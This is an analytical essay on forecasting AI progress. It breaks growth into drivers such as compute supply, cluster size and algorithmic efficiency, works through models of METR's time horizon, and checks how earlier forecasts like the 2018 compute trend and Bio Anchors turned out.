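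Demand can't exceed supply for long, because prices rise or companies ration access. In 2026, the price of GPU time rose, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying Anthropic customers were running into usage limits and outages. According to Axios, developers find shortages hard to avoid because they often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want.

To see the effect on training, suppose a developer splits 100 units of compute evenly between research and customers, and its total triples in a year. If customers' needs also triple, research grows from 50 units to 150. If customers' needs grow fivefold, customers use 250 of the 300 units and research stays at 50. The developer could turn customers away, but their payments help fund the next year's chips.

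In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans considers the shortage temporary. He attributes it to sudden demand from a single use, software development, and notes that a trillion dollars or more of data center investment is coming while models keep getting more efficient to run. Epoch AI also expects smaller models to take over many current uses. That would help everyday users more than developers, whose newest models and longest agent runs create much of the demand. A forecast of research compute should therefore project customer demand separately and subtract it, instead of assuming that half the chips will always go to research.

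### Whether another driver can take over

When training time stops growing, the most direct substitute is a larger cluster. With runs of fixed length, cluster capacity has to grow 3.65x a year to keep training compute growing at that rate. The capacity of the largest single data center has grown almost that fast, about 3.3x a year. But Colossus 2 is expected to hold the record until the second half of 2027, around when training runs reach their longest useful length, so both drivers may grow slowly at the same time.

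Developers can avoid the limit of a single site by training across several, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training compute is then limited by the developer's total fleet of chips and how much of it the developer will divert from experiments and customers. Epoch AI's 2025 lead-time analysis projected that this kind of reallocation could sustain 5x annual growth in training compute for only another one or two years.

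Algorithmic efficiency is the other main candidate. If growth in training compute falls from 3.65x to 2.38x a year, the yearly growth factor for efficiency has to be 1.53 times as large to keep effective compute on its old path, for example 4.6x instead of 3x. But where efficiency improvements depend on scale, slower compute growth also slows efficiency growth. In the earlier example, with a 1.5x yearly gain at fixed scale and a scale exponent of 0.5, efficiency growth would fall from 2.9x to 2.3x a year, and growth in effective compute would fall from 10.5x to 5.5x.

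Researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. Josephson points out that the most important algorithmic advances may need a large amount of compute to demonstrate. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this kind of objection is unconvincing and that there is a good chance AI systems could keep improving algorithms without more hardware. Anthropic's low-compute frontier models show that efficiency can replace larger training runs. They don't show that it can replace growth in research compute, because the company's total compute spending kept rising.

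A forecast shouldn't be cut separately for each date below, because capital spending affects chip supply, cluster size and power together, and developers can partly offset the limits on training time and on single sites. The dates for capital spending and world supply are less certain than the others because they depend on how much of world output investors will commit.

| Driver | Current growth factor | Limit | Likely date |
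| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training time | 1.4x | About 9 months per run | May 2027 (August 2025 to September 2029) |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | Number formats can't get much shorter | No clear date |
| Largest data center | 3.3x | Few sites ready beyond the size of Colossus 2 | Now until the second half of 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI's share of world compute | 1.3x to 1.6x | Roughly half of world compute | Late 2027 to early 2029 |
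| Capital spending | 1.84x | A few percent of world output | 2028 to 2030 |
| New computing capacity worldwide | 2.5x | Capital spending, memory and new chip factories | 2028 to 2030 |
| Power for the largest system | 2x | Two to three years to build a very large power plant | Gradual, with 9 gigawatts on trend in 2030 |
| Compute left for research | Varies by developer | Token demand growing 10x a year against supply growing 3.4x | Between now and 2030 |
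| Algorithmic efficiency | 2x to 50x | Compute for experiments and larger runs | When compute growth slows |

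## Putting the drivers back together into a forecast

Each date in that table applies to a single driver, but most forecasts have to give a date for a capability. This requires a formula that converts the drivers' growth into growth of the headline trend and accounts for how the drivers affect one another. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a simple formula for the time horizon. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

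### From compute to the time horizon

The model starts with an equation that makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency:

Y = F(A × C)

Another equation describes how efficiency improves when developers use an amount of compute E for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiment compute helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiment compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a level where the top and bottom grow equally fast. From then on:

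growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

(All growth rates in these formulas are continuous, so 4.2x a year is ln 4.2, or 1.44.) If the horizon rises as a power γ of effective compute, its growth rate is γ times the combined growth of C and A. And if training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, so:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

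Whitfill and colleagues derive the power law from past data. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models both grew roughly exponentially through 2025. If both growth rates are constant, γ must be constant too, and only a power law has a constant γ.

The model rests on these assumptions:

- Effective compute alone determines the time horizon, so inference compute has no separate effect.
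- The horizon keeps rising as the same power of effective compute beyond the range of past data.
- Experiment compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. More researchers, human or AI, would not speed it up.
- Ideas get harder to find at a steady rate.
- After compute growth changes, efficiency growth adjusts quickly.
- Training and experiments keep fixed shares of research compute.
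- New compute and new methods improve released models without delay.

The assumption about researchers rules out a software-only loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such loop begins.

The forecast also depends a good deal on whether training and experiments keep fixed shares of research compute. Suppose training starts at 10% of the total, roughly its share at OpenAI in 2024, and training compute grows 2.4x a year while experiment compute grows 5x. With λ/β at 0.95, an estimate the paper uses for OpenAI, a forecast based only on total research compute would overstate the horizon's growth rate by about a quarter.

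### The evidence and the original forecast

If the power law is right, plotting horizon against compute on log scales should give a straight line for models built with the same methods, and the slope should be the same across model families. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two open model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

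The researchers fitted one slope to all 30 data points but let each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The points leveled off somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient use of extra compute. When the researchers replaced each model's compute with the minimum needed to reach the same loss, R² rose to 0.949. The estimated γ is 0.454, so ten times as much compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

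The fit covers about four orders of magnitude in compute, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive, since it comes from only two families, Llama and Qwen, and still shows some leveling off. It also tests only the half of the model that describes how compute affects the horizon when methods stay fixed, leaving open whether experiment compute determines how fast methods improve.

The researchers based the forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. In this scenario, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the trend implies.

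Later milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If a slowdown starts in year S and reduces growth to a fraction r of its old rate, a milestone that was due in year T is late by:

delay = (T − S) × (1/r − 1)

If growth halves in year 3, a milestone due in year 4 arrives one year late, and one due in year 6 arrives three years late. The curve's shape matters even more. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed diminishing returns to compute, as the leveling off suggests there might be, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

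### Did compute speed up with the horizon in 2026?

The time horizon's doubling time has fallen from about 7 months to 3.6, so it is growing 1.9 times as fast in log terms. In OpenAI's past data, research compute and the horizon each grew about 3.3x a year. Research compute would now have to grow about 10x a year to keep the two in proportion.

Public figures show much slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4x a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, and its spending on compute is on course to triple in 2026. Anthropic's spending has grown 4x a year. If each dollar also buys 30% more compute each year, Anthropic's compute grows 5.2x a year. In log terms, that is 1.4 times the old growth rate, well short of 1.9 times. Anthropic's spending more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, a pace of over 10x a year, but part of that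 increase may have been a premium for fast delivery. Time horizons were also already doubling about every four months on METR's older tasks.

Something in the model therefore has to give way. Rearranging the equation for the horizon shows how much efficiency must have grown:

growth of A = (growth of Y / γ) − growth of C

With γ at 0.454 and training compute growing 4.2x a year, a horizon that doubles every seven months implies that efficiency grew 3.3x a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months implies 39x. The model's rule for experiment compute gives only 3.9x. If efficiency grew at that rate while the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, γ must have risen to 0.83, meaning that the horizon now responds far more strongly to effective compute than it did for Llama and Qwen.

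The timing suggests that both changes happened. METR's fit to models from 2024 alone, with a doubling time of 143 days, already shows about half of the increase in doublings per year. AI was doing little AI research then, but developers had begun to use reinforcement learning and inference compute in new ways. That part of the speed-up is evidence against a fixed relationship between effective compute and the horizon. The later part coincides with the period when METR thinks AI sped up research at Anthropic, which is evidence against leaving out labor. Leaving out labor is the bigger problem for forecasts because its contribution may keep growing.

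### Adding researchers, human and AI

An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues adds labor L to the equation for algorithmic progress, using a Cobb-Douglas formula like the one in Cotra's calculation. Efficiency then grows at this rate:

growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

They take α, the weight on labor, to be about 0.67 and note that OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6x a year. In this version, halving compute growth reduces the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Human staff change the result little because their number grows much more slowly than compute.

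AI can increase the effective amount of research labor much faster. The table applies the same formula with compute growing 4.2x a year and shows the growth rates the model eventually settles at.

| Growth in labor | Growth in efficiency | Speed of horizon growth | Reduction if compute growth halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6x (staff only) | 2.1x | 1.0 | 43% |
| 8x (staff, with AI adding a factor of 5) | 5.9x | 1.5 | 29% |
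| 16x (staff, with AI adding a factor of 10) | 9.2x | 1.7 | 26% |

A tenfold gain from AI within a year is close to Cotra's estimate for Anthropic. In this model, that gain would make the horizon grow 1.7 times as fast even if compute growth stayed the same. That is most of the speed-up METR has measured. The comparison is loose because Cotra's figure is for one company and part of the speed-up came earlier.

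The last column assumes that AI labor keeps growing at the same rate when compute slows. But AI researchers also run on chips, and they improve when developers train better models. Suppose research labor rises as a power φ of the time horizon. The horizon's growth rate is then multiplied by:

1 / (1 − γ × (λ/β) × α × φ)

With the paper's estimates, the product in the denominator is 0.29φ. If each doubling of the horizon doubles labor (φ = 1), the horizon grows 1.4 times as fast as it would without this effect. If each doubling quadruples labor, it grows 2.4 times as fast. When φ reaches about 3.5, each doubling multiplies labor by 11 and the formula no longer has a steady solution, because growth keeps accelerating. Below that level, halving compute growth still reduces the horizon's growth by 43%, because AI labor also grows more slowly. AI labor therefore makes a forecast less sensitive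 to a compute slowdown only if AI's usefulness can grow without more compute.

Developers may also respond to better AI researchers by buying more compute for them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a developer has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute for experiments. Labor then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

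Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to METR's guess that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, and attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute. This result assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same. For AI's share to return to 80%, the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5x with every doubling of compute. Tadepalli's explanation is plausible because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause but did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. The explanation also changes the forecast, since ten times as much labor raises research effort tenfold if experiment compute also grows tenfold, but only 3.5-fold if compute doesn't grow.

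### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a group that includes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, simulates this kind of feedback in its AI Futures Model. In the simulation, AI takes over more of the coding and then more of the work of choosing experiments, which requires a skill the group calls research taste. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added training runs to the simulation, since a better method improves the best model only after someone trains a model with it. This change made very rapid takeoffs less likely.

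One milestone in the model is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model requires an estimate of the effective compute needed to reach this milestone. The original version based that estimate on METR's time horizons, so its results depended heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that this setting, one of 33 parameters, could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

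Whether doubling times shrink or grow matters much more for distant milestones than for near ones. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months. If each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 23 months, and if each takes 10% more, they take 57. For a goal only 2.6 doublings away, the same two assumptions give 9 and 10 months.

The August version therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers). The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20x for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. All three methods produced similar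 dates, although the three forecasters' overall medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then implied that AI was speeding up progress more than the model had predicted. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. That fits METR's figures, in which the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, and 2 / 1.2 is about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had assigned less than a 4% chance to so large an effect by November.

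The group responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7x figure. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. A company that had one would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 gives a later date, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those futures than in most of the ones with 1.7x in November. Simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

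Filtering is a reasonable use of new evidence, but here it keeps only a small, unusual share of the simulated futures. If the model gave such low odds to what happened, its structure may be wrong as well as its parameters. Filtering would not fix a wrong structure, because the remaining futures share it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. The simple extrapolations seem a safer guide than February 2027, though most of them leave out further acceleration from automation.

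### A full example

Suppose we want to forecast when METR's time horizon will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The forecast starts at 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling every 3.6 months. The horizon has to double log₂(167/27) = 2.63 times, which takes 9.5 months at the current rate.

Suppose growth in a developer's research compute falls immediately from 4.2x to 2.4x a year, while the shares going to training and experiments stay fixed. In the proportional model, the horizon's growth rate falls to ln 2.4 / ln 4.2 = 0.61 of its previous value. The doubling time rises to 5.9 months, and the horizon reaches 167 hours after 15.5 months.

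The other versions need a starting rate for efficiency. With λ/β at 0.95 and compute growing 4.2x a year, efficiency grows 4.2^0.95, or 3.9x. The exponent γ then has to be 0.83 to match the current growth of the horizon, since the older value of 0.454 would give only 3.6x a year instead of 10x. If efficiency keeps growing 3.9x a year while compute slows to 2.4x, the horizon's growth rate is:

0.83 × (ln 2.4 + ln 3.9) = 1.85

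That corresponds to 6.4x a year, and the horizon reaches 167 hours after 11.8 months.

To include feedback, we can use the formula with labor and a weight α of 0.67. Suppose that human and AI labor together now grow 4.2x a year, and that this growth factor doubles each time the horizon doubles. Compute growth stays at 2.4x throughout:

| Horizon | Growth in labor | Growth in efficiency | Doubling time | Time taken |
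| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 to 54 hours | 4.2x | 3.3x | 4.9 months | 4.9 months |
| 54 to 108 hours | 8.4x | 5.1x | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 108 to 167 hours | 16.8x | 7.9x | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |

The total is 11.1 months. By the end, the horizon is doubling slightly faster than it does today, despite the slowdown in compute. Labor grows about sixfold over the whole period, which is not extreme compared with Cotra's estimate. Here are all the versions together:

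| Assumption | Months to 167 hours | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute growth stays at 4.2x (naive extrapolation) | 9.5 | September 2027 |
| Compute slows, efficiency slows in proportion | 15.5 | March 2028 |
| Compute slows, labor growth stays at 4.2x | 12.8 | December 2027 |
| Compute slows, efficiency growth stays at 3.9x | 11.8 | November 2027 |
| Compute slows, labor's growth factor doubles with each doubling of the horizon | 11.1 | October 2027 |
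| Compute slows, labor's growth factor quadruples with each doubling | 10.0 | September 2027 |

The proportional date is probably too late, even under the model's own assumptions, because efficiency growth does not fall as soon as compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this delay, which is reasonable for a forecast to 2033 but less so for one that covers 16 months. With λ set to 1, half of the adjustment takes about six and a half months, and the horizon reaches 167 hours after 13.3 months instead of 15.5. The date also depends on when the slowdown starts. If compute growth doesn't fall until May 2027, six months into the forecast, the proportional model gives 11.7 months even without this delay.

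For this goal, the choice of model changes the forecast date by half a year at most. The forecasts differ more for a more distant goal. Naive extrapolation reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of work, in 22 months, while the proportional model takes 37 months.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Each row of that table uses exact growth rates that nobody knows exactly. A forecaster can use random draws for the drivers, as the Direct Approach model did, and report the range of dates. The result depends on whether the drivers vary together. If the log growth rates of compute and efficiency have standard deviations σ_C and σ_A and a correlation of ρ, their sum has a variance of:

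σ_C² + σ_A² + 2ρσ_Cσ_A

Suppose compute grows 2.4x a year with a 90% range of 1.5x to 3.9x, and efficiency grows 3.9x a year with a 90% range of 1.5x to 10x. In natural logs, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.6, and γ is 0.83 as before.

| Correlation | Growth in effective compute (90% range) | Months to 167 hours (90% range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.7 | 4.5x to 20x | 9 to 18 |
| 0 | 3.1x to 28x | 8 to 23 |
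| +0.7 | 2.4x to 37x | 7 to 31 |

The median is 11.8 months in every row, but the range is nearly three times as wide with positive correlation as with negative correlation. The ranges extend much further above the median than below it because time is inversely related to growth. The AI Futures Project also expects a long late tail because compute and the human workforce will probably grow more slowly in later years.

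Compute and efficiency have reasons to be correlated in both directions. In the future, a funding shortage would reduce training compute, experiments, hiring and the chips available for AI researchers all at once, so their growth rates should rise and fall together. Estimates of their past growth tend to err in opposite directions, because efficiency is often estimated as a residual. A simulation should therefore treat errors about the past separately from uncertainty about the future:

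1. Draw a past growth rate for compute and one for efficiency, keeping only pairs that fit the measured gain in capability.
2. Choose γ so that this pair reproduces the horizon's recent growth.
3. Draw a future path for funding and chips, and use the same path for compute, experiments and AI labor.
4. Calculate future efficiency from those inputs, with a random value for how strongly it responds to each one.
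5. Find the date when the horizon reaches the goal, then repeat.

Choosing γ again for every draw makes the forecast much more precise. Suppose efficiency is the only uncertain driver, with the same range of 1.5x to 10x, and it continues at its past rate while compute slows to 2.4x. If γ stays at 0.83 in every draw, the 90% range is 8 to 21 months, but most of those draws imply past growth in the horizon well above or below the measured rate. Adjusting γ to match that rate narrows the range to 11 to 14 months. We can therefore make a fairly precise forecast while being quite unsure how to divide past progress between compute and efficiency, as long as efficiency doesn't change pace.

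Growth rates in successive years are also correlated, because data centers and chip contracts last for years. If the error in annual growth has a standard deviation of 0.3 in natural log units and is independent each year, the 90% range for compute after five years is about 3 times above or below the central forecast. That widens to about 12 times if the first year's error persists through all five years. A simulation that draws each year's growth independently will therefore give too narrow a range.

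The starting value also needs care, because ErnestScribbler estimated that the human task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3. Such an error mostly cancels in a forecast of METR's published figure, because METR would measure the start and the goal on the same scale. It doesn't cancel in a forecast about real month-long tasks, where starting from a horizon of 12 hours instead of 27 would add 4.3 months at the current rate and 7.1 months at the slower rate of the proportional model.

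Random draws within one model leave out uncertainty about which model is right. A forecaster can include it by giving each model a weight and drawing from the models in proportion. If the proportional model and the model with the strongest feedback in the table get equal weight, the average is about 13 months, which neither model predicts. Publishing both forecasts and their weights is more informative, since later data on compute and research speed could show which model is closer.

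## How past extrapolations and decompositions fared

Several well-known AI forecasts are now old enough to check. Some extrapolated a single trend and others combined separate drivers, and both methods have produced large errors.

### The 2018 compute trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5x a year. Custom chips accounted for some of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a US House committee to expect it to last another five.

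In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated how long anyone could afford the growth in computing used by the largest AI experiments. The price of computing was falling only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. By the log-share formula, higher spending supplied 76% to 92% of the growth in computing. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. At that rate, costs would reach $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year, 3.7 to 4.6 years later. A government willing to spend 1% of US economic output could sustain the trend for a little over a year more, and much better chips might add three or four years.

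The compute trend broke almost immediately, long before funding ran out. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Forecasters could easily have missed the break at the time, because estimates of training compute varied widely. One calculation put the game-playing system AlphaStar at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have kept it roughly on trend. The 2021 analysis gave 2 × 10²³, which a commenter corrected to 6 × 10²².

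*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, January 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the cost argument in more detail by pricing the 3.4-month doubling trend at Google's cloud rates. A training run on that trend would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than the entire US economy by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. The paper also forecast that by the end of 2025, one training run would need every AI chip in every data center for three years, and that having ten times as many chips would delay this by only a year.

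Lohn and Musser expected the compute trend to break within two to three years and suspected that it already had, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied for its release date. They were right that it would break. Growth that steep soon reaches its limits whatever the exact prices, so this kind of argument works even with poor data. But it gives only a latest possible date for the break and doesn't predict the growth rate afterward. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* examined when growth would return to its rate before deep learning, a doubling about every 20 months, or 1.5x a year, but growth has fallen only to about 4x a year.

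The table compares several extrapolations for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The first starts from Lohn and Musser's value for the line in mid-2020, and the others start from GPT-3.

| Growth rate used | Forecast for the largest run (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11.5x a year (OpenAI's 2018 trend) | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 75 times too high |
| 6.9x a year (frontier models, 2010 to June 2020) | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 3 times too high |
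| 3.2x a year (notable models, 2010 to June 2020) | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 times too low |
| 4x to 5x a year (models up to May 2024) | 1.5 to 2.8 × 10²⁵ | Within a factor of 1.5 |

Epoch AI measured the rate in the last row with GPT-4 already in the data, so that row isn't a real forecast. The two rows above it are a fairer test of naive extrapolation, which did reasonably well when the data covered ten years and many models. The 2018 trend covered six years and a small set of famous results. *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute* gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022, or 4.3x a year.

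Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early deep learning experiments used far less compute than was available. Researchers could scale up quickly by moving to small groups of GPUs, but runs above about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters. If so, some of the growth from running more chips in parallel, the driver OpenAI had correctly identified, was a one-time catch-up. Neither Carey nor Lohn and Musser would have found the catch-up by looking at budgets alone.

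### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published a much more ambitious decomposition. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, using several "biological anchors" such as the computation a human brain performs, and then asked when someone could afford that much. The affordable amount was the product of three drivers, each with its own limit, according to *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021):

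- FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement.
- Spending on one training run would rise to at most 1% of the largest country's economic output.
- Algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, with a total gain of between 10x and 100,000x.

Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast gave a median date of around 2053 for transformative AI. It is too early to score that date, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) checks the forecast's growth rates, using a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra had effective compute growing 3.6x a year, compared with 10.7x in Epoch AI's data. She was close on spending and chip prices but left out the growth in training time. Her largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she had growing about 1.3x a year, compared with 3x in Epoch AI's data.

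Alexander says the forecast involved crossing about twelve powers of ten in effective compute. At constant growth rates, with no limits, correcting one driver at a time gives these results:

| Rates used | Growth in effective compute | Years to gain twelve powers of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's | 3.6x | 22 |
| Training compute corrected | 4.7x | 18 |
| Algorithmic efficiency corrected | 8.3x | 13 |
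| Both corrected | 10.7x | 12 |

Algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in log terms. When Crox reran a later version of the model with Epoch AI's rates, its median moved to 2030.

Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this driver. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. She then lowered that rate, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. That adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error in log terms, and the rest came from applying a rate for an old, easy task to the frontier. Even the corrected rate is uncertain, since MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16x to 60x a year for recent models catching up with existing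 capabilities.

The model's range of forecasts was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts, partly because it used single values for important growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticized this and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed, though he had two more years of data. A sensitivity table like the one above would have shown that algorithmic efficiency was the driver most worth studying.

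*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) criticises the bio anchors model more harshly, arguing that it missed a driver entirely because reasoning models began to gain capability from compute at run time. A commenter replies that this gain was worth about two years of progress but matters little next to the many powers of ten still to come from training. Both points are compatible with Alexander's account. A missing driver matters much more in a two-year forecast of benchmark scores than in a thirty-year forecast of effective compute.

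The decomposition had an advantage over a bare date because anyone could compare its parts with new data and replace the one that was wrong. But a revision made in 2025 with 2025 data doesn't count as a successful forecast from 2020.

### The seven-month time horizon

METR published its trend in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour, which would grow to about 7 hours by November 2026 if it doubled every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours, nearly four times as long.

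The two figures come from different tasks, but the line was already too low on the older suite. For February 2026 it gave a horizon of about 3 hours, below the low end of the interval around the leading model's 12 hours. METR had revised that suite slightly in January, but this raised the previous leader's horizon by only about 10%.

Combining results from different suites can also distort the slope. The leading model of November 2025 had a horizon of about 5.3 hours on the old tasks. Going from there to 27 hours in a year would mean doubling every 5.1 months, slower than the 3.6 months METR found using the new tasks. A forecaster should therefore record which suite a forecast refers to and score it on that suite while the tasks remain hard enough.

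Signs of a faster rate had appeared by August 2025, when *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon doubling time at about 135 days that year, down from 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt had thought the horizon might jump much further, to 8 hours by that summer, if developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. They did expand it, but the jump didn't come, so identifying the right driver was not enough to predict the size or timing of its effect.

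Cotra's January 2026 forecast had an 80th percentile of 40 hours for the end of the year, although the rate since 2024 implied 43 and the rate for 2025 alone implied 54. She concluded that she should have extended the previous year's rate rather than the seven-year one. That would have helped her here, but a forecast based on a single year is sensitive to noise and one-time jumps.

### The slowdown that had not come by November

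Forecasters who looked at the drivers of AI progress in early 2026 had good reason to expect it to slow. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at their current pace for only one to two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure.

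*METR Time Horizons* used this to forecast that progress would slow in 2026 and return fully to seven-month doublings in 2027. Even then, two years of faster growth would leave horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend line, so the original forecast would still have been too low. One commenter thought the slowdown had already started, because horizons at 80% success seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3.

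By November 2026, METR's doubling time was still close to the 3.5 months the post had started from. The forecast runs for another year, and growth in reinforcement learning compute may have slowed as the post described, with another driver making up for it. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it has slowed.

The same post named AI research assistance as the main alternative. Its author guessed that AI would roughly double the pace of research and development in early 2028, once models had time horizons of about six months of work. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, mostly because of AI, when measured horizons were closer to a day of continuous work. The speedup therefore came more than a year earlier than the author expected, and at a much lower level of capability.

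(The compute-slowdown forecast by Whitfill and colleagues can't be scored yet, because the slowdown it assumes doesn't begin until 2028.)

### The case for a plain line

A naive extrapolation has only three inputs, while Cotra's model needed a rate and a limit for each driver, along with a set of anchors and weights for combining them. Each extra number is another chance to be wrong, and errors in multiplied parts compound. If five parts are each off by a factor of 2 in random directions, the product is typically off by about:

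2^√5 = 4.7

*Contra Alexander's half defence* uses this argument to defend rough estimates when every part is familiar, then gives an example in which an estimate of the number of US car dealerships is wrong by a factor of ten. The result is worse if the errors all point the same way, since five errors of a factor of 2 then multiply to a factor of 32. According to Alexander, the smaller errors in the biological anchors model did point the same way as the large one.

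Extrapolating the headline trend also captures drivers that nobody has listed. Developers have an incentive to look for a new source of progress when an old one runs out, and the headline trend includes whatever they find. In mid-2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) recalled that many people in late 2025 expected AI agents to need continual learning or a new architecture before they became useful. Agents improved sharply within two months, although Wiblin saw no progress on either. A forecaster who had treated those as limits would have done worse than one who simply extended the trend.

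When one driver slows, the others do not always make up for it. Growth in chips per training run slowed after 2017, and no other driver sped up enough to keep compute growing 11.5x a year.

### The case against it

Fitting the 2018 line more carefully would not have revealed the need for large dedicated clusters. In a more extreme example from Wiblin, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate of about 85x a year over five and a half months of 2026, and at that rate it would equal the world economy in early 2028. Only information outside the curve, such as the size of the economy, shows that this extrapolation must fail.

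Extrapolating only the headline trend also can't show how a policy that changes one driver would affect growth. If export controls reduced growth in the number of chips per training run from 1.69x to 1.3x a year and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2x to 3.2x a year, and the largest run after three years would be less than half as large as it would have been. Lohn and Musser relied on their breakdown for policy advice. They expected compute growth to slow, so they advised the US government to put more emphasis on training and attracting researchers, rather than simply outspending rivals on compute.

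### When a decomposition is worth using

The choice depends on the length of the forecast, how much of the growth comes from a driver near its limit, and how accurately the parts reproduce the total. Suppose a trend grows at a continuous rate r, and a driver that supplies a share s of this growth will stop growing in S years. After T years, the naive forecast will be too high by this amount in log terms:

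s × r × (T − S)

A decomposed forecast avoids that error but introduces another, because measured parts rarely combine to exactly the right growth rate. If the combined rate is wrong by d a year, the error after T years is d × T. The decomposed forecast is therefore more accurate when:

T > S / (1 − d / (s × r))

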